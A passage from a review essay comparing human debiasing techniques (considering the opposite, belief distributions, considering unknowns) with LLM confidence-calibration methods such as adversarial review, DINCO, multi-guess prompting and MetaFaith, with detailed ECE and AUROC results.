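Estimates made partway through a task show the risk of judging a technique by ECE. Kaddour and colleagues asked for a probability of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of each agent's steps. Confidence fell steadily, from 67% to 47% with GPT, from 87% to 67% with Gemini and from 58% to 17% with Claude, a pattern they call "cold feet". The fall barely helped predict failure, because average confidence on tasks that would succeed stayed within 5 points of average confidence on tasks that would fail. Claude's confidence even fell more on tasks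 that would succeed (46 points) than on tasks that would fail (38 points).

Yet this uninformative doubt produced lower ECE than the adversarial review. Three quarters of the way through, GPT had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.53, while its adversarial reviewer had an ECE of 0.30. At the halfway point, Claude had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.52, while its adversarial reviewer had an ECE of 0.24. By the last checkpoint, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two, but how much its confidence dropped was not significantly related to the outcome.

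Combining estimates gave a similar trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Taking the lower of the estimates from before the work and from the standard review improved GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave GPT's best AUROC in the paper, 0.68, but its worst ECE, 0.44.

The greater accuracy of unanimous predictions under adversarial review is weaker evidence of a benefit than it appears. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, and 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct. With adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as productive disagreement, but most of the patches failed, so any general lowering of confidence that pushed some estimates below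 50% would also have made the unanimous predictions more accurate.

### Searching code and searching memory

An agent that reviews a patch can find new evidence by looking at things the patch's author overlooked. In one task, a patch for the website Open Library was supposed to make an identifier available in search results. The standard reviewer saw a small, plausible addition to a list of fields and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that another function, which the patch had not touched, would leave the new field out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

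When a model answers a factual question from memory, its objections have to come from the same network that produced the answer. If the network lacks the relevant fact, asking for objections will not supply it. Writing out reasons may still bring up a fact that played no part in the first answer. This may have happened to Koriat's volunteers, who got 4% more of the questions right after filling in the grid. But the technique will probably catch fewer errors on factual questions than on code, and produce more hedging.

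A reviewer with access to evidence still has to find the right flaw and recognise that it matters. GPT-5.2-Codex could read the same kinds of files as the other two models, but its adversarial reviews were no better at separating good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues also describe an adversarial reviewer that gave a failed patch 85%, on the grounds that the concerns it raised were minor and did not affect the main use.

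Models that criticise their answers without outside evidence may also make them worse. Kaddour and colleagues cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and often did worse after trying. Stechly and colleagues found a marked drop in performance when models criticised their own plans. If accuracy falls after such a review, the model must have abandoned more correct answers than it repaired. The models tested are now outdated, and the results concern answers rather than stated confidence, but the same risk applies directly to considering the opposite.

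Calibration scores can hide this damage. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 factual answers, of which 60 are correct. After listing objections, it corrects four wrong answers, changes ten correct ones to wrong ones, and gives every answer 54% confidence. The model is no longer overconfident, and its ECE is zero because 54 answers are now correct. But the user has six fewer correct answers and still can't tell from the confidence scores which ones to check.

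A direct test on factual questions could borrow most of its design from Koriat's second experiment. The researcher would fix the model's first answer, then ask for a supporting reason, a contradicting reason or one of each before asking for a probability. The supporting-reason condition would show how much of any change comes from simply writing more text. In a separate run, the researcher would let the model change its answer and count how many correct answers it gave up.

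## Naming rival answers and spreading probability over them

A researcher can ask what else the answer might be, instead of asking for reasons against it. In the fullest version, called the belief distribution, a person assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Like considering the opposite, this should work by making people look at outcomes other than their favourite. Psychologists disagree about whether it does, largely because they have measured confidence in different ways.

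### Wider ranges in people

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested whether belief distributions reduce overprecision. In their first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead. They gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it, and also divided 100% probability among nine temperature bands, from below 40°F to 110°F or above.

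To compare the two, the researchers turned each distribution into a 90% range. They started with the most probable band, added neighbouring bands as long as the total did not exceed 90%, and then added the fraction of the next band needed to reach 90%. Suppose someone gives 50% to the 60s, 25% to the 70s, 20% to the 50s and 5% to the 40s. The 60s and 70s total 75%, so the range also includes three quarters of the 50s band and runs from about 52°F to 79°F.

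People's directly stated ranges contained the true temperature 74% of the time, and the ranges computed from their distributions contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, with 116 people online, the figures were 29% and 74%. In a third, 334 people dated the first elections of twentieth-century American presidents, and the figures were 54% and 77%. Filling in distributions also seemed to widen the ranges people stated later. People who had already filled in distributions for some presidents stated ranges averaging 20.8 years for the others, while people who had not yet seen a distribution stated ranges averaging 15.6 years.

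The midpoints of the computed ranges were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so people's guesses had not improved. Haran and colleagues do not report whether ranges widened most where the guess was worst, which would have been a sign of error detection. In the second experiment, the width also depended partly on the form people filled in. People given twenty bands used an average of 6.4 of them, and those given ten used 4.2. The first group used more bands, but not enough to make up for each band being narrower, so their ranges were narrower overall.

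### The same question for everyone

Hu and Simmons identified a flaw in this comparison in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022). People state one range directly, while the other is calculated from the probabilities they enter on a form. Someone who thinks a football team can't score more than 42 points may still put 3% in the box for 43 or more, just because the box is there. This widens the calculated range even though she is as sure of her guess as before.

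They solved this by measuring everyone's confidence with the same questions. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted things they could not look up, such as how many points a team would score that weekend or what percentage of survey respondents preferred pizza to pasta. Some first filled in a belief distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that it was right, or right to within a few points.

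In Study 2, 583 American football fans made predictions that were within five points of the truth 38% of the time, but on average they put the probability of this at 60.5%. Filling in a distribution widened the gap, raising the stated probability by 4.3 points compared with fans who had only made a prediction. In the nine of ten studies with such an untreated group, belief distributions significantly raised the confidence rating in seven and the stated probability in five, by roughly 4 to 5 points each time. They never significantly lowered either measure, though Hu and Simmons had expected them to.

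The older finding, that ranges computed from distributions are wider than ranges people state directly, also held in most of the studies that allowed the comparison. The exercise therefore made people look more cautious on this measure and more confident on the other.

Two results give good reason to trust the direct questions more. In Studies 9 and 10, one group first ticked every outcome band they thought possible and then filled in a distribution. More than 60% of them put some probability on a band they had not ticked. In Study 2, where people could bet on their predictions, the width of a person's range barely correlated with whether they would bet (−0.05 for stated ranges and −0.11 for computed ones). The rating and the stated probability each correlated with betting at 0.28.

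Belief distributions did not help people tell their right predictions from their wrong ones either. The correlation between stated probability and accuracy was about the same in every condition, so people seem to have become more confident in right and wrong predictions alike.

### How filling in the boxes reinforces a guess

Hu and Simmons favour the explanation that people build distributions around the guess they already have. Most participants put more than half of their probability on the three bands nearest their prediction, and those who put more there were more confident. One participant guessed 25% and then placed most of the probability between 21% and 40%. Someone who sees that the bands on either side are nearly empty may well conclude that the guess was good.

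This explanation came out of three failed attempts to find something better. In Studies 6 and 7, people gave their best, second-best and third-best guesses. This raised their confidence ratings by about 0.3 points in both studies, although it should have reminded them that other outcomes were likely. In Study 8, one group rated how surprised they would be if the answer fell in each band, which had no significant effect. Another group only ticked the bands that might contain the answer. Their confidence ratings fell by 0.23 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.047), and their stated probabilities fell by 1.8 points, which was not significant.

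Ticking bands and filling in a distribution both make people look at the whole range, but only filling in a distribution makes them divide up probability. Studies 9 and 10 therefore tested the two tasks separately and together. The table shows the change in stated probability compared with people who did neither, with asterisks marking significant changes.

| | Study 9 | Study 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking possible bands | +2.7 points | +1.7 points |
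| Filling in a distribution | +5.4 points* | +5.2 points* |
| Ticking, then filling in a distribution | +5.3 points* | +4.7 points* |

The pattern fits the explanation and also shows that the small benefit of ticking in Study 8 did not last. But adding a distribution to the ticking task raised confidence by only about 3 points, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that distributions raise confidence.

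Two exploratory studies asked people whose confidence had changed to say why. Many who became less confident said they had noticed outcomes they had not thought of. Most who became more confident said that the alternatives now looked implausible or their own prediction more likely. Considering a rival outcome helps only if it turns out to be more plausible than the person had assumed, which fits the finding that the trial lawyers gained nothing from listing weaknesses they probably already knew.

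Some protocols for consulting experts take a simpler approach and ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. Three online experiments with Canadians and Americans compared this order with asking for the best estimate first. Asking for the range first significantly improved the accuracy of the best estimate in only one of nine comparisons, and pooling the experiments showed a small benefit (0.285 standard deviations). The order did not significantly affect calibration. After the researchers rescaled everyone's ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time.

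### Asking a model for several guesses

The obvious counterpart in a model is a prompt that asks for several guesses and a probability for each. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this prompt on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, and cited psychology research on considering the opposite as its inspiration. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the prompt as a baseline.

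On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 when it gave one guess, 0.140 when it gave two and 0.056 when it gave four. Temperature scaling achieved most of that improvement without rival answers, lowering the single guess's ECE to 0.084. With temperature scaling applied to both, four guesses had a worse Brier score than one (0.185 against 0.165).

Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when a user accepts only its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. When the number of guesses rose from one to four, this average on SciQ fell from 0.843 to 0.815 for GPT-4 but rose from 0.744 to 0.763 for ChatGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ChatGPT's average fell from 0.545 to 0.455 although its ECE nearly halved. On easy trivia, the extra guesses raised GPT-4's ECE from 0.024 to 0.041. These results suggest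 that asking for more guesses mostly lowers a model's confidence in all its answers, whether right or wrong.

### When the right answer is on the list

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave models the rival answers instead of asking them to name their own. Nine models answered factual questions twice, once in their own words and once by choosing between the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions designed to be hard for leading models, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 without the options to 0.037 with them.

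Considering alternatives may not explain all of this improvement, because choosing among four options also made the task much easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. A model that cannot recall an answer may still recognise it, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 70% and 77% with the answer options and at most about 80% without them. Accuracy therefore rose by 38 points with the options, while confidence fell by roughly 10 at most. The confidence estimate is rough because the model declined to answer about 8% of the questions when it had no options.

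On TriviaQA, which is much easier, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 96% and its ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that seeing the options inflated its confidence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that is right 96% of the time has little room to be overconfident. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.045 of the ECE, so at least 0.038, or nearly half, must come from underconfidence.

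The study did not measure discrimination, so its results do not show whether the options helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones. A closer copy of the human experiments would show the same options in both conditions and vary only whether the model has to assess each one, because Koriat's volunteers saw both possible answers whether or not they had to list reasons.

### Dividing by the total

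Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models generate their own rival answers, which might not include the right one. They start from the idea that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about just because the claim is in the prompt. A model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to the claim that it was in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that it was in 1990. At most one of these claims can be true, so the probabilities shouldn't total more than 100%, and the excess is a sign that the model doesn't know.

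The method, called DINCO, uses that excess to correct the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and then produces several rival answers.
2. It rates each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the others.
3. A small language model trained to detect contradiction and paraphrase compares the answers. A rival that merely repeats another counts for less, and so does one that is compatible with the original answer.
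4. A program adds up the ratings and divides the original answer's rating by the total. If the total is below 1, the program leaves the rating alone.
5. The program averages the result with the share of repeated attempts in which the model gave the same answer.

With c₀ as the rating of the original answer, cᵢ as the ratings of the rivals and wᵢ as the weights from step 3, the fourth step is

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

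Suppose a model rates its answers to two questions at 0.80 each. It knows the first fact but is guessing at the second.

| | Known fact | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ratings of two rivals | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.70 and 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Normalised confidence | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Share of repeated attempts that agree | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final confidence | 0.90 | 0.50 |

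Ordinary recalibration would treat these two answers alike. The division can separate them because the rivals' ratings add new information. It can detect errors only if the totals are higher on questions the model gets wrong. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the totals for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, were higher on average when the model was wrong.

The next table compares the method with simpler ones. "Agreement" is measured over ten repeated attempts. For Qwen3-8B and the first set of GPT-4.1 results, the ratings are P(True) scores computed from token probabilities. In the last two sets, the models wrote their confidence as a number. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025.

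| Model, questions and type of rating | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, token ratings | Plain rating | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| | Agreement | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| | Normalised | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| | Full DINCO | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, token ratings | Plain rating | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| | Agreement | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
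| | Normalised | 0.164 | 0.222 | 0.729 |
| | Full DINCO | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, written ratings | Guesses rated together | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 |
| | Normalised | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
| | Full DINCO | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA, written ratings | Guesses rated together | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.566 |
| | Normalised | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.595 |
| | Full DINCO | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |

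With token ratings, the division improves both calibration and discrimination, so some of the gain comes from better error detection. AUROC also rose in the three other small models for which Wang and Stengel-Eskin give full TriviaQA results. The gains depend on removing duplicates. Without that step, normalising Qwen3-8B's ratings gave an ECE of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778, both worse than the plain ratings.

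Results are much weaker for written confidence, which is closer to what psychologists ask people for. The row "guesses rated together" uses the 2023 prompt, in which the model lists its guesses and their probabilities in one reply. The normalised version reuses those guesses as rivals but has the model rate each one separately before dividing by the total. ECE fell sharply in both models, but AUROC fell slightly in GPT-4.1 and rose slightly in Gemini. Full DINCO raised Gemini's AUROC to 0.697, but agreement among repeated attempts alone reached 0.748. Dividing written confidence by the total therefore makes these models less overconfident but not much better at spotting their errors.

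### Training for several answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to name rival answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with a confidence figure. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidence figures. For comparison, they trained the same model in a similar way to give one answer with one confidence figure.

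The experiments used three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model suggests diagnoses for a list of symptoms, and several can be correct. A modified version of HotPotQA has factual questions with one right answer, but some of the information needed to answer them has been removed. MBPP consists of short programming tasks. The table gives results for the model's first answer after single-answer training, then after three-answer training. The last row shows the Brier score of a model that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence.

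| | DDXPlus | HotPotQA (modified) | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| ECE | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.38 |
| Brier score of constant confidence | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.25 |

On the programming tasks, ECE fell by 0.16 while accuracy rose by 21 points, so the higher accuracy can explain the better calibration. On HotPotQA, naming rivals made calibration much worse. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to make its three probabilities add up to 100%. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would usually have given them a combined probability below 50%.

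The model also made its probabilities total 100% on a medical case where they didn't need to, because several diagnoses could be correct at once. It gave 45% to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis. Pneumonia and tuberculosis were both on the list of accepted diagnoses, but pulmonary embolism, which the model rated most likely, was not.

The bottom two rows of the table matter most for error detection. Whichever way the researchers trained the diagnosis model, its confidence in its first answer scored at best about 0.01 better than giving every first answer the same confidence. The model had learned almost exactly how often its first answer was right, but apparently very little about which first answers were right. Three-answer training clearly helps users who want alternatives, because the model found more of the accepted diagnoses (an average of 0.77 per case on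 the paper's measure, against 0.65).

### Considering rivals, or making the numbers add up

The closest counterpart to a human belief distribution is a prompt that asks for every plausible answer, with probabilities that must add up to 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested this prompt with several models, including GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen3-4B. For open-ended questions, the prompt included the option "None of the above", so the model didn't have to put all its probability on the answers it listed. This deals with the problem that three-answer training ran into. Without the option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

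They also tested variants of the method. In one, the model rated all the answers but did not have to make the ratings sum to 1. In another, a program divided each of those same ratings by their total. Comparing the variants shows how much of the effect comes from considering rivals and how much from the arithmetic. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC, averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions or two sets of open-ended ones.

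| | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open-ended | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Qwen3-4B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one confidence figure | 0.263, 0.648 | 0.277, 0.679 | 0.425, 0.658 | 0.630, 0.645 |
| All answers rated, any total | 0.223, 0.680 | 0.175, 0.733 | 0.391, 0.629 | 0.435, 0.693 |
| Same ratings, divided by a program | 0.109, 0.750 | 0.125, 0.674 | 0.145, 0.645 | 0.302, 0.636 |
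| Model makes the total 1 itself | 0.136, 0.760 | 0.100, 0.718 | 0.202, 0.670 | 0.331, 0.681 |

On multiple-choice questions, most of the improvement in calibration comes from dividing each option's rating by the total. Rating every option lowered GPT-4.1's ECE by only 0.04, and the division lowered it by another 0.11. In Qwen3-4B, the division accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement. The division also raised AUROC in both models, though only slightly in Qwen3-4B.

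On open-ended questions, by contrast, considering rivals produced 60% or more of the improvement in ECE and raised AUROC by about 0.05 in both models. Dividing by the total then lowered AUROC to slightly below its starting value. One likely reason is that the list of candidate answers may not contain the right one. If a model gives 30% to its best answer, 10% to a rival and 20% to "None of the above", dividing by the total of 60% turns the 30% into 50%, which makes a doubtful answer look fairly good. DINCO avoids this by never dividing by less than 1.

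Models gain from both naming rival answers and spreading probability over them, but spreading probability mainly improves calibration. It improves discrimination only when the ratings already contain a sign of doubt, as DINCO's token ratings and GPT-4.1's ratings on multiple-choice questions did. Considering rivals can help a model spot its errors when it has to generate the answers itself, though the evidence is a gain of 0.05 in two models.

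Results from training support the same conclusion. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had almost the same AUROC whether it gave two guesses or a full distribution (0.699 versus 0.705 on multiple choice, 0.752 versus 0.748 on open-ended questions). But the full distribution had lower ECE, by 0.08 on multiple choice and 0.06 on open-ended questions.

Belief distributions usually raise people's confidence but lowered these models' confidence, though the two results come from different measurements. Wang and colleagues took a model's confidence from the distribution itself and compared it with the figure the model gave when asked directly, a kind of comparison that Hu and Simmons criticised. This problem matters less for a model, because a user deciding how far to trust an answer can use whichever figure is more accurate. But these results don't show that writing out a distribution makes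 a model doubt its first guess. To test that, a researcher would let the model give its best guess, have it write a distribution in half of the conversations, and then ask in all of them how likely the guess is to be right.

In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) announced in April a study that uses belief distributions to measure certainty in people and models on the same task. A distribution counts as overprecise if it is narrower than the true one, with width measured as the average distance from the centre. This design can show whether models concentrate their probability too much, and whether they do so more than people. The study would need a further condition, without the distribution, to show whether filling one in changes the confidence of people or models.

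## Asking what information is missing and prompting reflection

The techniques so far have people look for counterarguments or rival answers among things they already know. Another approach is to ask them what they don't know. For example, someone guessing which of four cars has the largest engine may feel too sure because she hasn't considered that she doesn't know what one of the cars is.

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) attribute overconfidence partly to people's neglect of missing information. They compared their remedy, "consider the unknowns", with "consider the alternative". The latter is a version of considering the opposite in which people give reasons for an option they rejected.

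### Two missing facts per question

In Study 2, 254 people recruited at UCLA answered eight general-knowledge questions with four options each. Before stating their confidence, one group wrote down two facts they didn't know that would help them choose, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is". Another group wrote two reasons supporting an option they had rejected, and a third wrote nothing. In Study 3, 250 members of an online panel answered ten two-option questions without a writing task and then ten more with one of the two writing tasks.

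| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no task | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Study 2: alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Study 2: unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Study 3: alternative, before → after | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Study 3: unknowns, before → after | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 |

In Study 2, only the unknowns task lowered confidence. Considering the alternative raised accuracy without changing confidence, presumably because some people switched to a better option. (Walters and colleagues cite Koriat's 1980 experiment as a precedent, but they mistake its average confidence, 69.7%, for its accuracy.) The unknowns group was 8 points less overconfident, and nearly half of that gap also came from higher accuracy, though the difference in accuracy was not significant.

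Study 3 is easier to interpret because accuracy barely changed. Listing unknowns lowered confidence by 5 points and considering the alternative lowered it by 2, a significant difference. But the two tasks did not differ significantly in how much they reduced overconfidence in either study. There is therefore good evidence that considering the unknowns lowers confidence more, but only suggestive evidence that it reduces overconfidence more.

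### Did confidence fall only where it was too high?

Walters and colleagues recognized that a general drop in confidence would harm people who were already well calibrated. Study 3 drew its questions from nine domains, which let them check for this. They sorted the domains using the other group's ordinary answers, which prevents regression to the mean from creating a false improvement. The table shows the unknowns group's overconfidence in points, with negative figures for underconfidence.

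| Domains | Ordinary questions | After listing unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: order of US presidents, calories in food, calories in drinks, atomic weights | 15.3 | 6.8 |
| Calibrated or underconfident: life expectancy, distance from Kansas City, state populations, film revenue, fuel economy | −2.6 | −3.9 |

The 8.5-point fall in the first group of domains was significant and the 1.3-point fall in the second was not. For the effect to be selective, the two falls must differ, and that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Walters and colleagues report results by group, not by domain, so one or two domains could account for much of the pattern. Considering the alternative had no significant effect in either group.

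Listing unknowns may instead pull every confidence figure the same proportion of the way towards 50%, so that the highest figures fall most. Average confidence fell from 67.8% to 62.8%, which is 28% of the way. If accuracy stayed constant, a uniform 28% pull could produce falls of 8.5 points in the overconfident domains and 1.3 points in the others only if confidence had initially averaged about 80% and 55%, respectively. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the result is modest evidence against this kind of blanket hedging.

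However, this evidence is about domains, so it doesn't show whether people detect errors in individual answers. The table would look the same if people became less sure of every answer about presidents, right or wrong. The study doesn't report confidence separately for correct and wrong answers.

Study 1 gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 134 students listed the reasons for their confidence on three questions and later rated, on a seven-point scale, how far each reason concerned something unknown. When the same student rated her reasons one point higher, her confidence was 3.7 points lower, but her chance of being correct was 3.3 points *higher*. Walters and colleagues had not predicted this. The finding is only a correlation, but if noticing unknowns were a sign of error, accuracy should have fallen.

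The technique also depends on knowing enough to see what is missing. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons. Prompting can help an analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium notice that she doesn't know whether Iraq has any, but it can't help a novice who has never heard of enrichment notice the same gap.

### What longer training does

Metacognition is people's monitoring and control of their own thinking. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined 83 effect sizes from 46 articles, with 5,618 participants in all. Across all outcomes, the difference between trained and untrained groups was 0.585 standard deviations (g), a moderate effect, but the outcomes measure very different things.

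| Outcome | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (over- or underconfidence) | 7 | 0.490 | 0.083 to 0.897 |
| Sensitivity (discrimination) | 8 | 0.327 | −0.056 to 0.710 |
| Efficiency (discrimination, allowing for performance on the task) | 8 | 0.619 | 0.170 to 1.068 |
| Questionnaire and interview scores | 60 | 0.627 | 0.403 to 0.851 |

Training significantly reduced bias but did not significantly improve sensitivity. However, the intervals overlap almost completely, and efficiency, arguably the fairer measure of discrimination, did improve. There is too little data to tell whether people learn to spot their errors or only to lower their confidence.

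Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and interviews, in which people may report better self-monitoring after a course that taught them to value it. The analysis also found signs of publication bias. Of the 46 studies, 30 tested programmes lasting more than a month, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a single question asked before a confidence rating, and even weaker evidence about the effect of a sentence added to a prompt.

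### A test nobody has run on models

No study has yet directly tested the technique of considering the unknowns on language models. Michael and colleagues cite Walters's result and suggest that prompts for reflection might help models, but did not try any. Apart from a forecasting prompt that asks for sources of uncertainty, the nearest counterparts ask models to criticise their answers, recall facts, hedge their wording or judge whether a request is complete.

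The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could extend the test proposed earlier for considering the opposite by adding a condition in which the model lists two missing facts, and by including some domains in which the model starts out underconfident.

The technique may help models less than it helps people. One of Walters's participants, comparing the fuel economy of two cars, wrote about not knowing their engine sizes. A model could probably write a similar statement about almost any question, so the technique may have the same weakness as asking for objections. A model may also resemble the novice with the uranium, because a gap in its training data can hide both a fact and that fact's relevance.

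### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried the simplest possible prompt for reflection. After ChatGPT-4o had answered a question, he asked, "Could you be wrong?" He shows three conversations from July 2025:

- ChatGPT had to assign each of a list of words to Sara or John. It gave Sara the words about home and family and John the words about work. After the follow-up, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.
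- In a medical question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that does not exist, ChatGPT picked one of the diagnostic scenarios although "I don't know" was an option. After the follow-up, it remarked that the disorder appeared to be fictional.
- ChatGPT described the "too much choice" effect, in which a larger selection supposedly makes people less likely to choose, without mentioning that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. After the follow-up, it brought up failed replications.

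Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The conversations show that a model can produce relevant criticism that it left out of its first answer. The Glianorex case is the most useful of the three because the follow-up exposed a mistake that should have stopped the model from answering.

But Hills measured neither accuracy nor confidence, and he chose all three questions because he expected a flawed first answer. ChatGPT began every reply to the follow-up by agreeing that it could be wrong. If it does the same after a correct answer, its agreement doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a user who lowers her trust each time does so for both alike. Hills also suggests repeating the follow-up until the model runs out of criticisms. This may well reveal something important,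 but it also produces a long list of doubts about answers that were fine. To find out whether the prompt detects errors, someone would have to try it on both right and wrong answers and compare the replies.

### Recalling facts before answering

An older study measured what Hills did not, though on models that are now obsolete. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 list relevant facts and their sources and reason about them before answering. They took the idea from research on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first thing that comes to mind.

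With this prompt, ECE fell from 0.303 to 0.228. Zhao and colleagues also used MacroCE, which averages the error in confidence on correct answers (1 minus the confidence) with the error on wrong answers (the confidence itself). Lowering every confidence figure by 10 points doesn't improve MacroCE, because it adds 0.10 to the first error and subtracts 0.10 from the second. MacroCE fell from 0.546 to 0.470, so confidence on correct answers must have risen relative to confidence on wrong ones.

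Other prompts had the opposite effect. Asking GPT-3 to break a question into smaller ones and answer them together lowered ECE to 0.260 but raised MacroCE to 0.660, so calibration improved while confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The benefit of Fact-and-Reflection also depended on the wording of its last instruction. Changing "Answer" to "Explain and Answer" raised MacroCE to 0.717. These figures all average two scores based on token probabilities. They exclude stated confidence because it had done worst in a preliminary comparison.

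The prompt also led GPT-3 to add remarks such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence" to 8.8% of its answers. Only 25% of those answers were correct, against 67% of the rest. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 60% of the answers with such remarks were correct, against 70% of the rest. The remarks look like error detection, though they appeared in only about 18% of the wrong answers. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the expected answer, so a reply that the question could not be answered on current evidence automatically counted as wrong.

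### Wording that matches a model's own uncertainty

Most users never ask for a probability and have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tried to make that wording "faithful", meaning that a model sounds as sure as it is. They measured how sure it is by sampling 20 more responses to the same question and counting how many supported each claim. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for a response is then

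faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − agreement|

They average this score over ten levels of agreement, so a model that states everything flatly gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models they tested in 2025 scored about 0.5 or worse. Most were open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Tulu families, and the others included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

MetaFaith generates prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedged language. The table compares average faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions, under a plain request to express uncertainty, prompts that only explain hedging, and the full MetaFaith prompts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote prompts, and the table gives both scores where they differ.

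| Model | Plain request | Hedging only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.74 |

The metacognitive framing helps in every model, but hedging instructions alone account for half to three quarters of the improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the framing is crucial, but much of the problem seems to be that models don't use hedges unless shown how.

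A faithful answer can still be wrong. Suppose a model has learned the wrong birth year for an actor and repeats it in all 20 samples. Stating that year without a hedge earns a perfect score of 1. If the model instead writes "possibly 1980" and the judge rates that wording at 0.4, the score drops to 0.4, even though the user needed the hedge. Faithful wording conveys only how much the samples agree, so it can warn users about errors when the model's answers vary, but not about errors the model makes consistently.

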